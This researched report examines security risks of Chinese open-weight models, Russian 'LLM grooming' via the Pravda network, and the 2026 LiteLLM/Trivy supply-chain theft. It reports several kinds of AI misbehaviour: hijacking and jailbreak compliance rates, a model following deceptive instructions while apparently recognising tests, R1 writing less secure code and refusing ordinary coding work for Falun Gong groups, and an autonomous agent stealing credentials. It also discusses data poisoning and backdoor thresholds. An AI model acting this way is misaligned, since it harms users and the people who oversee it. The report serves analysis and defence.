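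When CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests and the US models answered 8%. This matters less to a firm deciding whether its own systems are safe, because someone who uses a jailbreak is usually misusing the model, not attacking its owner. It matters more if the firm offers the model to the public.

NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. The gap was much wider in Chinese, where V3.1 matched such narratives in 12% of its answers, compared with 5% in English. The US models did so in 2% to 3% of theirs. The security news site i-HLS wrote that DeepSeek's answers to the 190 test questions "consistently reflected" party narratives, but these percentages don't support a claim that strong.

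CAISI has a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to test Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick greeted the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The comparison also favours GPT-5 and Opus 4. These are closed models, which outsiders can use only through an online service that may filter requests before they reach the model, while CAISI tested DeepSeek's bare weights, to which a careful customer could add filters. CAISI's political test covered only Beijing's narratives, so it does not show a buyer in Brazil or India whether American models favour Washington's.

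Still, CAISI has published results that don't suit its government. In 2025 it found that a US model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, but by May 2026 it found that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, noting that an independent index shows the gap in ability between American and Chinese models holding steady, while CAISI finds it widening. That dispute is about capability and doesn't bear directly on the hijacking results, where a 12-fold difference is too large for a modest bias in the comparison to explain.

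### Later models from China

The hijacking figures are now more than a year old, and at least one Chinese developer has done much better since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in e-mails, calendar events and documents, and none of them worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking therefore seems to depend on engineering effort, which a company can increase under any government.

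Censorship follows a less consistent pattern. CAISI's results don't fit the claim in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official, that Chinese models become more aligned with the party with every release, in English as well as Chinese. In CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with those for V3.1.

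More recent evidence on censorship is scarce because CAISI appears to have stopped publishing it. Its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covers only ability and cost. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing the findings and noted that it had lost two directors since April. Political control of CAISI's publications is not new. According to Just Security, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

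Other evaluators have begun to fill the gap, mostly on different questions. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American study, assessed the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with them. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, an October 2026 model. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests but could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Fangcun says it took no money from DeepSeek, and it warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

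### Less secure code for Tibet

None of these tests looked for sabotage. The result that comes closest to suggesting it is from CrowdStrike (2025), an American company that sells security software and advertises it in its account of the research. Its researchers tested whether politically sensitive words, even ones unrelated to the task, would make R1 write less secure code.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and told the model who it was working for, such as a bank or a human rights group, and sometimes where, such as Taiwan or Tibet. With 121 combinations of these details and five attempts at each task, every model received 30,250 requests. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the request contained no such details. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1 wrote severely vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases. CrowdStrike calls this an increase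 of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, where the baseline rate would give about 48. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps could easily appear among 121 combinations. The stronger evidence is that references to Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, since chance gaps would not cluster around subjects that Beijing censors. But CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one combination, so the size of the overall pattern is hard to judge.

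Another language model graded the code, and it was right on about 91% of the 85 answers that a human also graded. Random grading errors tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, but the political words might have affected the grades directly. Regrading the same code with those words removed would show whether they did.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. The sites worked, with sign-up forms and a page for administrators, but they never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and read users' data. In 35% of attempts, the site stored passwords insecurely. Sites R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

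### Telling a side effect from sabotage

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens national unity. To comply, DeepSeek may have trained the model on many examples in which a mention of Falun Gong or Uyghur activism led to a refusal or a hostile answer. Such training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so the model may come to associate these topics with unhelpful behaviour in general. Mentioning one of them in a coding request may then make the code worse, even without training on deliberate security flaws. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow lesson to unrelated tasks "emergent misalignment".

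R1's refusals show a similar conflict. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which amounts to a partial loss of service for such a group. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, before the final answer refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

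Some details fit carelessness better than sabotage. In one example, the payment code R1 wrote for a financial institution in Tibet was not valid in its programming language. A saboteur needs code that runs, because the victim will fix or discard code that doesn't. The choice of victims is weaker evidence either way, since Beijing would have reason to spy on Uyghur groups, and flaws in their websites would be useful to it whether or not anybody planned them.

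To test whether the flaws require intent, researchers could take a model with no political training, teach it to avoid the censored subjects without using any code, and repeat CrowdStrike's test. If the same flaws appeared, censorship alone would be enough to explain them. Researchers could also check whether the sensitive names make R1 worse at arithmetic or translation. A general decline would suggest a side effect, while flaws of one exploitable type, found only in code, would suggest intent. The customers listed in CrowdStrike's test included one "run by the Islamic State", a name that models from any country would link with harm. CrowdStrike did not publish the separate result for that customer, which would show whether the effect is specific to political censorship. Proof of sabotage would probably have to come from inside DeepSeek, such as training data that paired the sensitive names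 with planted flaws.

The customer gets vulnerable code whether the cause is a side effect or sabotage, but the remedy differs. Retraining the model or switching to another can deal with a side effect, which nobody has tried to hide. A saboteur would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and the experiments with secret loyalties suggest that outside testers would then miss the sabotage.

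### What local copies solve

A firm that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines keeps its data off DeepSeek's servers and avoids the flaws that security researchers have found in DeepSeek's phone app. It also has a fixed file that DeepSeek cannot change, which it can test, retrain and compare with a trusted copy. An inference provider in the firm's own country offers some of the same protection, if the firm trusts that provider with its data.

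Running the model locally doesn't remove the other risks, because they are in the weights. CAISI and CrowdStrike both tested local copies, so their findings about hijacking, censorship and insecure code apply in full to a firm that runs its own copy. Nor does running it locally fully protect the firm's data. The weights can't send anything by themselves, but an agent that uses them and has access to e-mail or the web can send data out if an attacker hijacks it or if someone has hidden such behaviour in the model.

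| Risk | Using DeepSeek's own service | Running a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the maker | Yes, as part of normal use | Only if the model can act online and misbehaves |
| Censorship | Present | Present, but the firm can try to retrain it |
| Weak resistance to hijacking | Present | Present, but the firm can add filters and limit the agent's access |
| Deliberate sabotage | Possible, and the maker can alter the model at any time | Possible, but fixed in a file that others can study |
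| Loss of access | The maker or its government can end the service | The copy keeps working, though updates may stop |

Open weights also let users remove protections. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. Users can also remove censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which the San Francisco company CTGT used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a new model for financial work. The DeepSeek model's output denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model's output stated that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities.

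CTGT used 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about China and a similar one that wasn't, and had models from four American companies judge the answers. It had expected some censorship to carry over, as political preferences did in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues. The result covers one pair of models, and CTGT sells models made by this method, though it says the ones it sells don't use Chinese models. Albergotti adds that nobody has produced solid evidence of backdoors in Chinese models. That fairly summarizes the public record, but it is weak reassurance because backdoors are so hard to find from outside.

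### Government bans

On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek products. The order dates from July and gives agencies 60 days to request exceptions, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*. It covers 102 agencies and extends to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports. There was no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek in their working systems. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

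Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) explains that the department has no authority over the military or intelligence services. Those services already had their own limits on DeepSeek. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency banned it in January 2025 and that Congress restricted it in intelligence systems later that year. Belgium, Italy and Taiwan forbid officials to use it, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict its use.

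The order's best argument is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems, and officials' questions could reveal a good deal about their agencies' work. The argument about sabotage is much weaker. In the passage that TechRadar quotes, the department says the models "may contain malware" and cites flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but those flaws are not evidence about what is in the models' weights. Banning local copies may still be sensible for sensitive work, since nobody can yet show that a model is free of sabotage, but that reasoning applies equally to Qwen, Kimi and GLM, which the order does not name.

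The US government has acted without proof of tampering before. The Just Security essay recounts that in June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, however good the product was. That reasoning fits a downloaded model less well than a program that sends data home and receives constant updates. The essay opposes a quick general ban, partly because a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It proposes public testing and voluntary NIST standards, which federal buyers could later adopt. The test results could then justify restrictions on particular models, developers or uses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had no general ban on these models as of mid-October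 2026.

### How widely Western firms use Chinese models

American and European companies have continued to adopt these models, mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in July 2026, in *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, that more and more firms in Europe and Silicon Valley were using them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers many models, in the week after its release. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there, by Fangcun's count. But OpenRouter's customers live all over the world, and most large companies buy from OpenAI or Anthropic through other channels, so these figures don't show what share of Western firms depends on a Chinese model.

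Many people may use a Chinese model without knowing it. Albergotti notes that the American coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A programmer who pays for an American product may therefore be relying on Chinese weights, and code written with it may later reach a defence contractor. CTGT's chief executive says banks and other regulated firms have been more hesitant, partly because censorship might bias a model's answers about, say, the risks in Chinese property.

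Large American hosting firms do little to help customers judge the danger. When Microsoft began offering R1, it said it had tested the model, but according to its current documentation, quoted by Just Security, models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". That leaves the testing to customers, most of whom have less skill and money for it than Microsoft.

### Dependence on American models

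For most of the world, American models are foreign too. A ministry in Jakarta or Brasília that uses ChatGPT sends its questions to a company under American law, and American authorities, like China's, can compel companies to hand over data. Independent courts and a free press make abuse harder to hide in the United States than in China, but they mainly protect Americans. The worry that models follow a political line also extends to American ones. The title of a newsletter by Uren (2025), *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, pairs the Chinese model with one from Elon Musk's company.

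The owner of a closed model can withdraw it, a risk that a downloaded Chinese model largely avoids. Washington already restricts access to AI chips. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires an American licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule covers chips, not models, and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, but Washington could require licences for access to models too.

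China is moving in the same direction. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and immediately required companies to register certain foreign sales and licences in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). It is unclear how far the rules will apply to models that anyone can download. They could cut off foreigners' access to future versions, but not to the copies they already have.

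A smaller country that chooses an American closed model may thus get better resistance to hijacking, but it cannot inspect the model or be sure of keeping access to it. A Chinese open-weight model stays available and can keep data in the country, but may come with censorship and faults that are hard to find. Models can also harm local interests in ways that neither superpower would test for. According to Just Security, Estonia's foreign intelligence service caught R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states.

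These problems make a reasonable case for domestic models. A government can inspect their training data, set their rules through its own laws and keep them running during a diplomatic dispute. But few countries can afford to train a leading model, and a weak one may be easier to hijack than the foreign model it replaces. Most countries would still need American chips. A cheaper option is to run essential services on a tested open-weight model hosted on domestic machines, with a second model from a different country ready to take over. Foreign closed models would be used only for work that can stop for a while.

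## The Pravda network: state propaganda written for chatbots to read

A government can influence what a chatbot says by publishing web pages that the chatbot reads, without having its own AI company or a way into someone else's. The best-documented attempt is the Pravda network (*pravda* is Russian for "truth"), a large group of websites that automatically translate and republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The aim is to get chatbots to repeat false claims, which makes this an attack on integrity. The pages contain ordinary text rather than the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Developers can't block this kind of attack completely without cutting their chatbots off from the web.

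### An audience of machines

Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, described 108 new domains and subdomains in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) and estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, this estimate is probably too low because the sample left out some of the most active sites. UNITED24 Media reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 Pravda sites.

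Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The sites have no search function, many pages scroll badly, and the translations contain obvious mistakes. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was meant to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

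This evidence of intent is circumstantial. Automated sites are often shoddy because nobody spends money on them, and Dougan's speech doesn't show what the network's operators had in mind. They may have been aiming at search engines. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites a profile by a group of Russian exiles, who say the founder began his career in web development and search optimisation. The people who run Russian campaigns also exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of articles look impressive in a report to funders. The risk to chatbot users is much the same whatever the motive, because a page that ranks well in a search engine can also reach a chatbot.

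### Training data and live search

Pravda's text can enter a model through its training data. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion pieces of web content at a time. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

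That share is more than ten times what Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, and DFRLab cites their figure of 250 documents as a warning. The comparison is weak because nothing else in the training data contradicted Souly's documents, whereas a model's training data contains much other material about Ukraine that can contradict a false claim.

DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorized such text by giving it the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test most Pravda articles because they are newer than the model's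 training data. The test measures memorization and not how the model would answer a user, since a model that can reproduce an article may also have learned that the article is false.

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers faster through live search than through training data. A chatbot with web access turns the user's question into a search query, fetches several pages and writes its answer from them, so a new article can affect answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it. New training data has no effect until the developer releases its next model, often months later. Search is also easier to repair, because a developer can block a site immediately but would have to retrain a model to remove all trace of an article from its weights. However, a blocked site's text can still reach the chatbot through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and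 X* (2025) describes Pravda links in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of the social network X add to posts.

### What the audits measured

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the network 33% of the time. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 stories in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone trying to spread the story. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to Pravda articles. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the story in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

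*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found far less repetition of false claims a month later. The researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, in four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to back up a false claim.

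*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank on extremism and disinformation, counted citations instead of errors. The study put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites.

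In January 2026, the Ukrainian project Policy Genome tested six newer models on seven false narratives in English, Ukrainian and Russian, according to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*. The Western models were mostly accurate. DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29%), and Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, did so in six of seven (86%). Alice sometimes replaced a truthful answer with a refusal, so its results probably reflect Yandex's choices more than anything planted on the web.

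In July, the British think tank Demos ran a larger test on a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the EU has sanctioned. The researchers drew 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Five models gave 3,000 answers. Of these, 16.6% served the operation's aim and another 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source, according to lead author Miller (2026, in *AI Manipulation*). The models openly rebutted the claims in 52% of answers (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026).

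The highest rate of repeating false or contested claims appears in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an October study for the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites. The study tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

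| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each asked in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeated the false story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 from 4 chatbots | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages | 300 from 4 chatbots | Cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
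| Policy Genome, January 2026 | 7 false narratives in three languages | 126 from 6 models | Supported Russian propaganda | Low for Western models, 86% for Alice in Russian |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from one Russian operation | 3,000 from 5 models | Served the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |

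### Why the results range from 5% to 70%

The researchers measured different things, so these figures don't show that chatbots got worse between 2025 and 2026. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, much closer to the NewsGuard and Demos results.

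The wording of the question also matters. In the test by Maristany de las Casas, the share of answers citing Russian state-linked sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's questions were leading or malicious. One was why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the ban as fact, according to an AFP report carried by Nukta. When Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it, none of the answers linked to Pravda, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* criticises the Demos test for its leading questions. But real users ask leading questions too, especially after seeing a false story elsewhere, so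 an audit that used only neutral questions would understate the problem.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of subject. A data void is a subject that few reliable pages cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers contained a Pravda link. They also asked five questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers contained Pravda links. For five questions borrowed from NewsGuard, 14 of 160 answers did.

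Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming, but the two explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a Pravda page, and grooming, if it happened, would explain why the page was published. The researchers also built some of their obscure questions from stories that only Pravda carried, so it isn't surprising that Pravda pages turned up. Their better argument is that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it, while someone deliberately exploiting data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects.

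Results also varied widely by chatbot. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 Pravda links, in 27% of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. All of them could draw on the same web, so how a company selects and ranks sources probably matters more than how many articles Russia publishes.

NewsGuard's rate may also be weaker evidence of Pravda's influence than it seems, because chatbots may be bad at recognising false news whether or not a state has targeted them. Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI and other chatbots lie twice as often* reports that a later NewsGuard audit, which also covered ten chatbots but tested false news claims in general, found a rate of 35%.

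### From a repeated claim to a changed belief

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the Armenian laboratories, and 10 million ask whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine. If the chatbot repeats a false claim in 30% of its answers to both questions, it misinforms 300 people about the laboratories and 3 million about NATO. The laboratory figure may be reasonable, but the NATO figure is almost certainly far too high, because auditors measured rates like 30% mainly on obscure subjects and leading questions.

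A low rate on a common question could still do more damage. If the true rate of Pravda links on common questions were 3%, 96 independent answers would contain no Pravda links about one time in 20. Alyukov's result therefore can't rule out a 3% rate, particularly since the 96 answers came from only three questions. At that rate, 300,000 answers to the NATO question would contain a Pravda link, a thousand times the number of false answers about the laboratories. Researchers can't estimate the total without knowing how often people ask each question, and only the chatbot companies have that information.

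24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian media between October and December 2025. ChatGPT sent about 88,000 of those visits to RT, which gets hundreds of millions of page views from other sources. Chatbots matter more to smaller sites. Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to one Pravda site. These figures exclude people who read a chatbot's summary without clicking a link.

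None of the audits measured what people believed before and after reading an answer. Someone who asks why Ukraine's president banned Truth Social may already believe that he did, in which case a bad answer reinforces the belief instead of correcting it. Other readers may distrust the answer or forget it. But someone who checks an unfamiliar story may be easier to mislead than someone who comes across it by chance. Alyukov and colleagues cite a study by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to check false stories became more likely to believe them. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to read an answer that states a false claim as fact, one that repeats it with a warning, or one that leaves it out, and then testing their beliefs a few weeks later.

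Publishing more doesn't guarantee more influence, even with human editors. Before Armenia's 2026 election, pro-Russian outlets there published about 16% more than a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* (2026). Over the same period, direct citations of Russian-origin content in mainstream Armenian media fell from 44 to 23 per 1,000 articles.

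### Other governments

Russia is the most studied case, but other governments use similar methods. According to Lawfare, Russia, China and Iran all exploit data voids. DFRLab also searched Common Crawl for pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most of the firms' pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved those pages without their text. It did save the firms' press releases, which were plain text. Llama could reproduce one of these almost word for word, a Chinese state broadcaster's announcement of its documentary about the Iraq War.

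In 2025 Israel reportedly hired the American firm Clock Tower X for a campaign that included websites and other content meant to influence GPT models' answers. The firm declared the work under the American law on foreign agents. Officials and journalists in Washington can therefore see who is paying, but a chatbot user learns it only if the answer names the client. The audits above tested only pro-Russian claims, so they don't show how often chatbots repeat Israeli, Chinese or American ones.

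Any government can hire a company to get its pages into chatbot answers. Miller counts more than 50 that sell this service, called "generative engine optimisation", and most of their work is presumably ordinary marketing. A government can publish its views under its own name without attacking anyone, and a chatbot that quotes a foreign ministry by name is working properly. But a government, whether ally or rival, is manipulating chatbots when it hides its role, knowingly spreads falsehoods or makes one source look like many. Demos found the last of these tactics in material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which reached the models' answers through 437 different links.

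### Ranking, reliable pages and regular audits

The first test of blocking known propaganda sites had discouraging results. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 to 1 out of 34. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was small, but the result makes sense if the same claims also appear on unlisted sites. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article from an obscure Azerbaijani site in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions. GDI supplies exclusion lists to advertisers, so it had little reason to play down their effect.

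Labelling state-linked sources could help when chatbots fail to block them. Of the 30 answers in Alyukov's test that linked to Pravda without supporting a false claim, only one identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated its claims as one side of conflicting reports. Maristany de las Casas wants companies to build a shared, regularly updated list of state-linked sources, so that chatbots can block them or tell readers who is behind them. Developers could also remove listed sites from Common Crawl data before training. This would help smaller companies most, since they depend more on public data and filter it less carefully.

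Reliable pages can fill some data voids. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects before propagandists do. This is practical for lasting subjects, such as what a foreign laboratory in Armenia does, but reporters can't debunk every invented event. GDI asked both models whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. No mainstream outlet had covered the capture because, GDI says, it never happened. Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. An answer like that gives users the information they need even if no one has published a correction.

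Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from stating the capture as fact to finding no evidence for it. An audit that asks each question once can therefore mislead. Auditors should repeat their questions, include common ones alongside obscure ones, and publish the full list. Alyukov and colleagues did this and say NewsGuard did not. Auditors also need larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a company had cut its error rate from 5% to 2.5%, they would need about 900 independent answers before the change and another 900 after it. Each of those samples would be more than twice the total in Alyukov's study.

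## LiteLLM and the hosting firms: break-ins at the software around the models

Stealing passwords, prompts or research usually requires a break-in, unlike publishing propaganda for chatbots to read. In 2026, thieves repeatedly got in through the software and hosting firms around the models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that by May attackers had found no way past the core security of the leading models, and had instead tampered with the libraries and connectors that link those models to other programs. Google makes leading models, so it has a reason to call them resilient, but the thefts described here fit its account.

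LiteLLM is a free library, or package of ready-made code, that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one connection. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. LiteLLM often runs on machines that store keys to databases and cloud accounts, as well as API keys, the passwords a program uses to identify itself to a paid service. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with the library to steal these keys.

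### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The trouble began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that searches software for known flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated release system and took an access token, which works like a password. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish tampered versions of Trivy.

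LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically when preparing their software for release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe three weaknesses that let attackers use this precaution to break in. The release system hadn't pinned Trivy to one exact version, so it picked up the tampered one. Every step ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read material intended for other steps. That material included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the theft or made it much harder.

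On 24 March the attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. They left the project's public source code alone, so reading it would not have revealed the tampering. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that a program hidden in these versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the program ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Some of the people affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

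### Two and a half hours on PyPI

Accounts differ on how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installation. The download count supports the longer figure. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered versions, which over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with an average of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM together. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, the rate would be about 780 a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetch whatever version is newest.

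Customers who had pinned an older version or used LiteLLM's own cloud service were safe. Most of the others were exposed only briefly because the attackers had been careless. SOCRadar reports that a bug in the malware made it keep starting new copies of itself until machines ran out of memory, and engineers who investigated the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and 12 more followed. Without the bug, the malware could have kept collecting secrets for much longer.

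PyPI now advises programmers to wait, for example three days, before they install a new version of any package. That would have protected them from both tampered releases. But waiting delays urgent security fixes unless programmers make an exception for them, and it works only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. Users found this malware because it crashed their computers. If nearly everyone waited, finding malware would depend on the researchers who scan new packages, and they might miss malware that caused no crashes.

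### Counting the victims

In August several security companies published analyses of a large archive that appeared to contain the stolen data. Most of the data came from earlier in the campaign, although headlines called it the LiteLLM breach and said it had exposed more than 2,500 companies. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had begun collecting data from 2,085 of them (95%) before the tampered LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from 22 minutes after TeamPCP began tampering with Trivy. The Trivy scanner therefore seems to have exposed far more organisations than the LiteLLM library did.

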